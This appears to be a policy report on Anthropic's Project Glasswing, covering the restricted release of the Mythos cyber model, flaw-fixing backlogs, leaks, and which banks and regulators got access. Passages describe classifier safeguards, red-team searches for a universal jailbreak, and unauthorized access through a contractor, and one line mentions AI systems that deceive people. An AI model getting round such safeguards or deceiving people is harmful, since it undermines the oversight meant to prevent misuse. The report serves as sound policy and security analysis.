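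This is a sensible way to choose recipients if the aim is to protect people who are not on the list. When a browser maker repairs its browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. Manion's order for warning software vendors follows the same logic. The approach works less well for an organisation that runs its own unusual software, such as a water company with a custom control system, because nobody else will find and repair its flaws. Anthropic's choice of banks and countries also caused disputes.

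### How many flaws the recipients fixed

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). According to Anthropic, most partners had found hundreds each, and several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

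Nobody seems to have published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed. In *Glasswing*, a German review of the figures, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can count only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. Repairs that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products do not appear in the count. There are some indirect signs of progress. A Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times as many repairs as usual, and Oracle said it was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

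The open-source figures are much less encouraging. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of them, which on 2 November showed the following.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models report a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firm reports a flaw to the project's maintainers | 5,087 |
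| The maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |

Seven months into a project meant to get flaws fixed, maintainers had fixed about 12% of those reported to them. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious ones, or 14%. The share had not risen, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the 12% figure covers flaws of every severity and includes many reports that were only a few weeks old.

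Some critics put the figure lower still. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since early September. He counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list that gives the status of each flaw.

Garrity's earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), shows why the figure of 15 is misleading. In it, he noted that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, more than double the ledger's 202. By November the dashboard's figure had risen by 208, so fixes had not stalled, even though the ledger's patched count had barely changed. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by explaining the mismatch, which Garrity had already complained about.

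Even the higher figure represents slow progress. Maintainers were releasing about 100 fixes a month in the autumn, and about 4,450 reported flaws were still unfixed. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix them all, even if Anthropic reported no more. Many of the reports are probably wrong, which would make the real backlog smaller. Anthropic's dashboard does not measure how many users have installed the fixes.

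### Why fixing became the bottleneck

A machine now finds a flaw in a few hours or less, but people still do most of the later steps. Anthropic or one of six outside firms first reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then understand the report, design a fix and release it. In May this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, partly because other people were sending them worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked it to slow down.

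Landolt and colleagues' model of the race between attackers and defenders accounts for the time it takes to ship a fix, but not for the same few volunteers having to handle thousands of flaws at once.

Reports also backed up before they reached maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others are real but that it has lacked the capacity to report them.

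Anthropic bypassed this queue by sending another 3,225 reports without an outside review, often because maintainers had asked for everything. On 8 October it also launched a scanner that lets open-source projects request a search and sort through the results themselves. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he published, nine had yet to be assessed. He rejected 19 of the other 25, about three-quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

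Several things may explain why curl's experience seems hard to square with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. The rate covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. And curl is an unusually hard test, because people have checked its code so often that few flaws remain. If a scanner raises the same number of false alarms in every project, they will make up a larger share of its reports in projects with fewer real flaws. The reports are still tiresome for Stenberg. Since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of them.

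Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Because Claude rates nearly everything as serious, its ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first.

Delay also wastes some of the head start. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, and he warned that others would find more as the list aged. In November he took 1,654 entries marked as duplicates as proof of this, but he seems to have misread them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so these entries show careless record-keeping, not that outsiders found the flaws first.

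Companies that repair their own code have moved faster, since they don't have to persuade an outsider to accept the fix. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security product for businesses, its users fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale to the public.

Others have tried to make open-source repairs easier. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that GitHub and Microsoft, in a pilot, cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own small project has reported 120 flaws, each with a demonstration that it is real, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These efforts are far smaller than Anthropic's, and a small project can pick the easiest cases. Still, the high rate of fixes suggests that maintainers respond when someone else has done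 the checking.

A larger attempt is Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the software firm Chainguard. It merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported in June that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches. The Linux Foundation has started a similar group, Akrites, with a shared response team. Both are coordinators, like CERT/CC, and appeared only after the surge in reports had begun. Anthropic would probably have achieved more in the first two months if a similar group had existed in April.

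### Epoch AI's review

Some of these flaws might have been found without Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached different conclusions about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI gave two reasons why some commentators had thought the two models roughly equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

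Epoch AI had no good test of how well AI models find software flaws, so it counted the serious ones that 21 organisations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mythos Preview may not account for the whole rise, because Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million to spend on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

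Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. It thought the gain there probably came from fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. The later severity figures don't refute this, since Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with human maintainers. They suggest, though, that the improvement started from a low level.

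If money and attention produced much of Glasswing's benefit, a developer copying the scheme could deliver part of that benefit earlier, and without secrecy, by paying people to search their own code with the best model already on sale. Anthropic said that Glasswing had prompted many organisations outside the scheme to search their code with models already on sale. Early access to the new model would still help defenders see which flaws an attacker could exploit.

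### Sixty-three days

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. The lead time was 63 days from the announcement of Glasswing, plus the few weeks some partners had already been using Mythos Preview.

| From 7 April 2026 until | Days |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces the second group of recipients, 2 June | 56 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
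| The earliest date by which Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up, 2 December | 239 |
| The latest such date, 2 June 2027 | 421 |

Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a single flaw, so a project that learned of one on 7 April could still have been within its deadline when Fable 5 came out 63 days later. The second group had at most a week, and its members had to pass the security check first.

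Affected institutions also had no release date to plan around. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that growing confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the timing. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. The filing gave Anthropic a reason to want an impressive new product, but there is no evidence that it determined the date.

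In practice, the release of Fable 5 ended the head start only if its safeguards failed. Anthropic runs separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag some harmless requests. They flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

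Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably bypasses the safeguards for any request, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't rule out such tricks and aims instead to make them slow and expensive enough to notice in time. This is weaker protection than keeping the model private, because anyone can now try to get past the safeguards.

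Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. It is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and it costs less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. So defenders kept an advantage after 9 June, though an American export-control order soon took both models offline for a few weeks.

### Whether rivals caught up

On 2 June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Epoch AI's trend implies a similar timeline. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, the frontier as a whole would be expected to reach its level in about November, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027 based on the confidence interval.

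At least one rival may have matched Mythos before Anthropic made its estimate. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported on 14 May, 37 days after Glasswing's announcement, that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI's index puts ordinary GPT-5.5 well behind Mythos, so whether OpenAI had caught up depends on which versions and tests one compares. Either way, Anthropic could not have counted on being the only company with such a capable model for six months.

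A rival's model threatens the head start mainly if criminals can use it, and other developers have restricted access much as Anthropic did. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies. Its equivalent of Glasswing is called Daybreak, and several companies belong to both. Google restricted its release of Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026.

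Anthropic originally gave access to a list of members it had chosen itself, whereas OpenAI's vetting system can grow by admitting more of the people who qualify, which matters to organisations not on Anthropic's list. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On 6 October it opened three levels of access for which security teams can apply, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them, called Specialized Access.

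CX Today, a trade publication, described competitive tensions over how developers distribute such models. Each developer keeps its own list of recipients, so a company that makes hospital software would have to satisfy every developer separately, and a small company may not have the staff to do that. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, which would solve this problem if developers were willing to let someone else choose the recipients.

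### Two leaks

Information about Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model. In March, a draft of the announcement turned up in a data store that the company had left open to the public. Fortune reported that the model existed, and shares in security companies fell.

This leak came from the developer, which CERT/CC's formula would not have predicted because the formula assumes that the organisation giving the warning keeps its own secret. The harm seems to have been mostly financial. People who sold security shares in a hurry lost money if they misjudged the news, and anyone who had heard early could profit from the sudden fall. Criminals learned that a powerful model existed but could not use it. Banks, hospitals and software companies that Anthropic had not contacted also learned of the model, so the mistake gave them a few weeks' rough notice.

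In April, within weeks of the launch, press reports said that outsiders had used Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor. This was potentially much worse than the March leak of a draft announcement, because the outsiders could have used the model to search for flaws. There is no public sign that anyone used this access to attack a real target, but that is not conclusive, because victims often can't tell how an attacker found a flaw.

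Restricted access had one advantage here over a leaked document or a downloaded model. Mythos Preview runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can cut off an intruder as soon as it identifies one. Meta could not do this after its Llama model appeared online in 2023. But Anthropic can't take back what an intruder has already learned from the model.

The incident also gives a rough check on CERT/CC's arithmetic. If each of 50 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking each month, there would have been only a 5% chance of a leak in the first month. One event is weak evidence, but access to a working model is probably harder to guard than an embargoed email, because an organisation that uses the model every day has to give access to many employees and often to suppliers. With 200 recipients, the same formula gives an 18% chance each month. A security check on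 each new member, like the one Anthropic required in June, should lower the risk if it covers the member's contractors.

### Marketing, or a real danger?

The most common criticism is that Anthropic exaggerated a danger to advertise its product. In April, a sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that the company was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Two months later, the security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and "just says 'trust us'", and he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

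An organisation that finds an unrepaired flaw can't publish it without helping attackers. But secrecy also suits a company with something to sell, and for a time outsiders couldn't verify much of Anthropic's account. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. This proves that Anthropic recorded a particular claim by a particular date, though not that the claim was correct.

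Independent tests by AISI and Epoch AI have since settled part of the argument. Both found a real advance, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had published an alarming video about Mythos within days of its announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was 50/50 on the question in the title.

Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. He takes this as a sign that the danger was never as great as Anthropic implied. But low exploitation would also be expected if Anthropic's work had succeeded, since the purpose of finding flaws first is to prevent their exploitation. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparable set of flaws that Anthropic did not find. Garrity also argues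 that the work of sorting reports has shifted to the volunteers whom Glasswing promised to help. This claim is better supported, and curl is the clearest example.

### Who benefited

Another objection is that Glasswing made strong companies stronger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described it as a programme that limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. The named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had no access. A customer choosing between two security companies in May had some reason to prefer the one with Mythos.

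Anthropic can fairly reply that these companies' software reaches billions of people, so there was no better place to start if the aim was to protect as many people as possible quickly. This argument is stronger for Apple and Microsoft than for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, although security companies also protect their customers and can share what they learn with them. Anthropic asked partners to share lessons with one another as far as they could, but this did little for competitors outside the project.

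In August Anthropic began offering limited use of Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that it would not trust with direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that most of the risk comes from letting people instruct the model directly. A customer who receives only suggested repairs to its own code can't ask for an exploit. Business customers could now run Mythos 5 on their own code through Anthropic's security product, and Anthropic began working with other security toolmakers to build the model into their products. It also set aside $35 million for securing open-source projects, again as credits rather than cash.

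This partly eases the trade-off between telling more organisations and keeping the secret. A hospital that could never have passed Glasswing's entry check could get some of the same protection through a supplier, without anyone at the hospital being able to misuse the model. Anthropic made the offer 136 days after it announced Glasswing, and 73 days after it put Fable 5 on general sale.

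## Which banks and regulators got Mythos

Anthropic's choice of recipients for Claude Mythos Preview favoured some institutions over others, most clearly among banks. Banks run a lot of old software and compete with each other, and they have to answer investors' questions in public, so reporters soon worked out which ones had the model. Most of the largest American banks had it within two weeks of its announcement. Britain's biggest banks and the US Federal Reserve were still waiting in July.

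### The meeting on 7 April

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators classify all six banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread through the financial system.

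Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know what Mythos and similar models could do, and to take precautions. They published nothing, but the news was out within two days, and Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television. He said the bankers had been in town for other meetings that day, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The guest list may therefore have depended on who was in town as well as on risk.

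The officials warned the banks but did not give them the model. JPMorgan, whose chief executive missed the meeting, was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as a recipient.

### Who had the model

The table combines Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) with later reports on Britain, the euro area and the Federal Reserve.

| Institution | Access to Mythos | Evidence |
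|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | From the start | Anthropic named it |
| Bank of America | From the start | One unnamed source |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | By mid-April | Their chief executives told analysts |
| Citigroup | By 20 April | One unnamed source |
| Banks operating in Britain | Very few by 14 July, mainly arms of American banks | A government adviser |
| Big British banks | No date yet in July | The chief executive of one of them |
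| Euro-area banks | None in May, and no clear date since | Press reports |
| Federal Reserve | Still asking on 15 July | Its chairman's testimony |

Reuters did not report whether Wells Fargo had access. JPMorgan probably got access at most a few weeks before its closest American rivals, and Bank of America may have got it just as early. By naming only one bank, Anthropic made the arrangement look more exclusive than it was. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and a source expected someone to raise this with the Treasury.

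By mid-May, the banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Promises to British and European banks

Reports about European access conflict mainly because the early ones described plans. On 16 April, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). A few days later, Cyprus Mail carried a Reuters report that British and other European banks would get it within days or weeks, after security checks.

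Most of them did not get access. Later in May, The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that no euro-area institution was on Anthropic's list. On 14 July, 89 days after White's interview, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank, whom the British government had appointed to advise on AI in banking, said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access. Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that these were mainly the British operations of American lenders.

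Anthropic told Seers that it had begun giving Mythos 5, the newer version, to organisations outside the United States, so some of them had it by mid-July. Nobody seems to have published when a euro-area bank first got the model. That is only weak evidence that none had it, because European banks are more guarded than American ones. When S&P Global asked about Mythos in May, Standard Chartered and UBS declined to comment and Deutsche Bank would not discuss particular models. European banks have been able to apply for access since October, when Anthropic opened its new access levels to applications.

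### The White House's part

The White House opposed a wider release at about the time European banks expected to get the model. The Wall Street Journal first reported the opposition on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Reports differ on whether Anthropic wanted to add 120 companies or reach a total of 120. A total of 120, the figure in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, is more plausible because about 50 organisations already had access and 70 more would make 120.

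Officials gave two reasons, security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic rejected the second, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The administration and Anthropic had only just begun to repair relations after a dispute over military use of the company's models, so other motives are possible.

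The White House's objection probably explains part of the delay, though Anthropic's own checks may explain some of it too. On 2 June, five weeks after the objection, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding.

Ten days after that, an export-control order made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5. The British government asked for an exemption, but American officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). When the American government began to relax the order on 26 June, it let some American companies have the model first (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Nationality now openly affected who could have the model, whereas in April Anthropic had said it was choosing organisations by the importance of their software.

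### What European authorities asked for

Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, discussed access to Mythos in Rome on 21 April. His speech, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), opened with the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future has arrived but is unevenly distributed. Nagel said all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also called the model a "double-edged sword" (Koranyi, in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*) and wanted authorities to prevent misuse, which is hard to achieve alongside wide access.

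His colleague Michael Theurer, who is in charge of supervising banks, wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially request the technology from the United States rather than from Anthropic alone (*Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*).

Euro-area finance ministers demanded access to Mythos in May, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. The Commission met Anthropic, received a technical briefing, and sought a way for European banks to have their defences tested with the model. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported that Anthropic would miss a European Parliament hearing on 6 May because it was invited at short notice. Spain later called the talks deadlocked.

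The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, publicly focused more on preparing them without access to Mythos. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," said Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, in ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026). In ECB's *Interview with Les Echos* (2026), Claudia Buch, who chairs the board, was asked whether European companies were at a disadvantage to American ones. She said the ECB was in contact with its international counterparts, but that what mattered was for banks to use the technology they already had.

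By 9 July the finance ministers were talking about building an alternative. They invited the head of Mistral, a French AI developer, to discuss AI and cybersecurity with them (Eurogroup (2026)). In *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026*, their president spoke of growing AI companies that would remain in Europe. BNP Paribas was already working with Mistral on a European answer to Mythos. This could give Europe more say over a future model, but banks with unrepaired flaws in 2026 needed help sooner.

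### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve helped warn the banks about Mythos in April, but on 15 July, 99 days after the Treasury meeting, Powell's successor as chairman, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate committee that the Fed still did not have the model. CNBC reported his answer in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

Warsh told Senator Jack Reed, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." Warsh had been asking authorities across the government for a range of new models, both for the Federal Reserve and for other institutions. His answer suggests that by July a request to Anthropic alone was not enough, although he did not say who had refused or delayed his request.

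The Federal Reserve supervises banks and also runs Fedwire, a system banks use to send each other very large payments. A flaw there could do more damage than a flaw at any one bank. If Anthropic was choosing recipients by how many people an attack could harm, the Federal Reserve should have been near the top of the list. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC he was surprised the Federal Reserve had been left out.

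It isn't publicly known whether the Federal Reserve has since received access, or how much other AI models helped it in the meantime. CNBC said the lack of access left the Fed vulnerable, but nobody has reported a specific flaw that the Fed missed.

### Protection, competition and who decides

The most serious complaint is that protection is unequal. Attackers may soon have tools as good as Mythos, and a bank that has not searched its systems with something similar may not fix a flaw before they find it. Its customers would bear much of the harm, though they had no part in deciding who got the model.

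The largest banks matter most to the financial system, which is a good reason to put Citigroup ahead of a small savings bank. But it does not explain why American banks came before HSBC, Barclays, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, which international regulators also class as systemically important. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in July that no country could seal itself off, because financial systems cross borders. A serious failure in London would reach New York.

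The smallest banks might gain little from having the model themselves. Many rent their technology from outside companies, and Buch warned that an attack on a provider that several banks share could threaten the whole system. A developer with room for only a few more recipients could protect more small banks by giving the model to the companies that run the banks' software.

Nagel's phrase "competitive distortions" and the American banks' question about JPMorgan both concern commercial advantage. This is a weaker complaint, because unlike a trader who profits at someone else's expense by seeing an inflation figure early, a bank that repairs its software takes nothing from its rivals, and may make them safer if they share its systems. It could still gain indirectly, through cheaper repairs or by reassuring corporate customers, but no public evidence shows that any bank won business this way.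 Christian Sewing, who heads Deutsche Bank and had more reason than most to object, told reporters in April that everyone was trying to get access, but that it was right to limit it for now.

The remaining complaint is that one company or one government should not decide which banks are safe, and it would apply even if Anthropic had chosen perfectly. Theurer feared that businesses without the technology could become dependent on state help. Rees concluded that Britain should build its own AI and deal with developers in countries such as France and China.

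Someone has to choose who gets access while a model is dangerous, and Anthropic knew the model best. A government has a better claim than a company to make national security decisions, but the American government answers to American voters, who have little reason to care about a Spanish bank's customers. Published criteria and a neutral body to hear appeals would help. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries and which Bailey chairs, might be able to recommend recipients. Anthropic had agreed to brief it on the risks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*. EU authorities were also planning guidance on how AI providers could give European organisations access (Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*).

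### Did caution justify the delay?

Anthropic had to check that each recipient could keep the model secure, but the checks alone do not easily explain a three-month wait. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had passed by mid-April, though they may have started earlier than the British banks or already had closer ties to Anthropic. Even so, the source who told Reuters about the checks expected them to take days or weeks.

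The risk of misuse is a better argument, especially after outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April. By CERT/CC's formula, adding 20 of Europe's largest banks to about 200 recipients would raise the chance of a leak in any month from 18% to about 20%. Adding 110 banks instead, roughly the number the ECB supervises directly, would raise it to about 27%.

Based on these rough figures, the fear of leaks is a reason not to give Mythos to every bank, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from Europe's 20 biggest banks.

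### What a bank could do with the warning alone

Banks had unequal warning for only two days, until the press reported the meeting at the Treasury. After that, a bank in Frankfurt knew much of what the chief executives in Washington had heard. Canada's central bank met its major banks to discuss Mythos on 10 April. Access to Mythos remained unequal for months.

A bank can do a lot with the warning even without access to Mythos. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell suggested tighter access controls and better systems for detecting attacks. Elderson told banks to install software updates faster, because AI can now examine an update and work out within minutes which flaw it repairs. The ECB wanted banks to stop relying on monthly updates and to check their contractors' security as well as their own.

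Banks could also search their own code with other models. OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5, which by Epoch AI's estimates was about four months behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws and may have been less far behind at finding them. A bank that got the warning in April and immediately started searching with any model it could buy might well have ended up safer than one that got Mythos but was slow to fix flaws.

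But Theurer pointed out that banks without the model could not test "which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". This gap matters most for software that a bank wrote itself decades ago. The lack of access also makes a bank's own assurances hard to judge. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the British financial industry was "prepared" for the new models (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)), though Britain's largest banks had not been able to try Mythos on their systems. A month later Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, judged euro-area banks broadly unready (CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*). The two statements concern different banks, but a supervisor has less reason than an industry group to be reassuring.

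On 7 July Buch wrote to the heads of the euro area's large banks and asked for action plans by 31 October, according to FMA's *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). She wanted faster repairs, closer oversight of suppliers and, over the longer term, replacements for ageing systems. Banks that ignored her would not be fined, but the ECB might use the plans to rank banks and press those lagging behind (The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats*). The plans were due 207 days after the meeting in Washington, which is slow for a threat that Elderson measured in minutes, but Bessent and Powell do not seem to have set any deadline.

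A middle course is for a trusted party to run the model on a bank's systems and tell the bank what it found. The Commission was asking for something like this in May. Britain's AI Security Institute already had Mythos Preview and could perhaps have tested a few British banks, given Anthropic's permission and enough staff. In August, Anthropic made a similar offer, which let customers receive repairs without instructing the model themselves.

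Warning a bank without helping it can also leave it legally exposed. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by Yale Journal on Regulation, Cornell Law School graduate student Ovais Rehman Shah describes what could happen if criminals later break into one of the banks at the April meeting. Shareholders could argue that its directors ignored a clear warning, investors could complain that its public filings left out a known risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given the warning. Because nobody kept an official record, each side would have to reconstruct what Bessent and Powell said. No court has yet decided whether such a warning can support these claims.

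Shah wants regulators to decide in advance what justifies such a meeting and who must attend, and to give attendees a confidential written summary for each board's risk committee. Agencies may resist, since lawyers can demand written records in court. His list of required attendees covers the largest American financial institutions and major energy and healthcare organisations, so it would still leave out small and foreign banks. Regulators could send those banks a version of the summary too. A page describing what a model can do and which precautions to take would give an attacker very little that newspapers had not already printed by 10 April.

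## Telling the government first

A developer that wants to warn schools, banks and hospitals itself has to know which ones to contact. It could instead tell one government office, which would warn everyone else. The American government had little experience with this before 2026. Chip makers did not tell it about the Meltdown flaw during the embargo, and when the Treasury warned bankers about Mythos in April, it called in only those from a few of the largest banks. Researchers had already designed a more orderly process.

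### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024 researchers proposed a system called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. A dual-use capability is an AI ability, such as finding flaws in software, that seriously threatens security or public health but may also help defenders. The researchers adapted the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure and interviewed 66 experts while developing it.

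A finder, who might be the developer, an outside tester or a whistleblower, reports the capability to a coordinator. The coordinator, ideally an office inside the federal government, sorts reports by urgency and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies, companies and other organisations that can reduce the harm. Each kind of danger would have a lead agency and a standing group of defenders, so one message could reach them all. The health department might lead on biological weapons, for example, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on hacking.

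The researchers illustrated this with an invented case:

1. Partway through training a model, a developer discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
2. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA.
3. CISA checks the developer's tests, finds the results alarming and informs the National Security Council, which advises the president. The developer tightens security around the model.
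4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several critical industries so that their owners can repair them. Policymakers require AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
5. A year later a hostile country has a similar model and uses it to attack American infrastructure, with very little effect.

The first steps in the researchers' example resemble what happened with Mythos 22 months later, except that Anthropic chose most of the defenders itself. The ending now looks optimistic because the example leaves out the shortage of people to write and check repairs, which slowed Project Glasswing.

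They were mainly concerned with the earlier stages. In 2024 nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, or even an agreed definition of them. Companies also had reasons to keep quiet, since a report might leak their trade secrets or get them into legal trouble. To confirm that a model could design an illegal drug, for example, someone might have to break the law by making the drug.

The government was poorly organised to use the reports it did get. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to share test results, but the Commerce Department office that received them was not set up to pass them on widely. For some dangers, such as an AI system that deceives people or acts on its own, no agency was clearly in charge.

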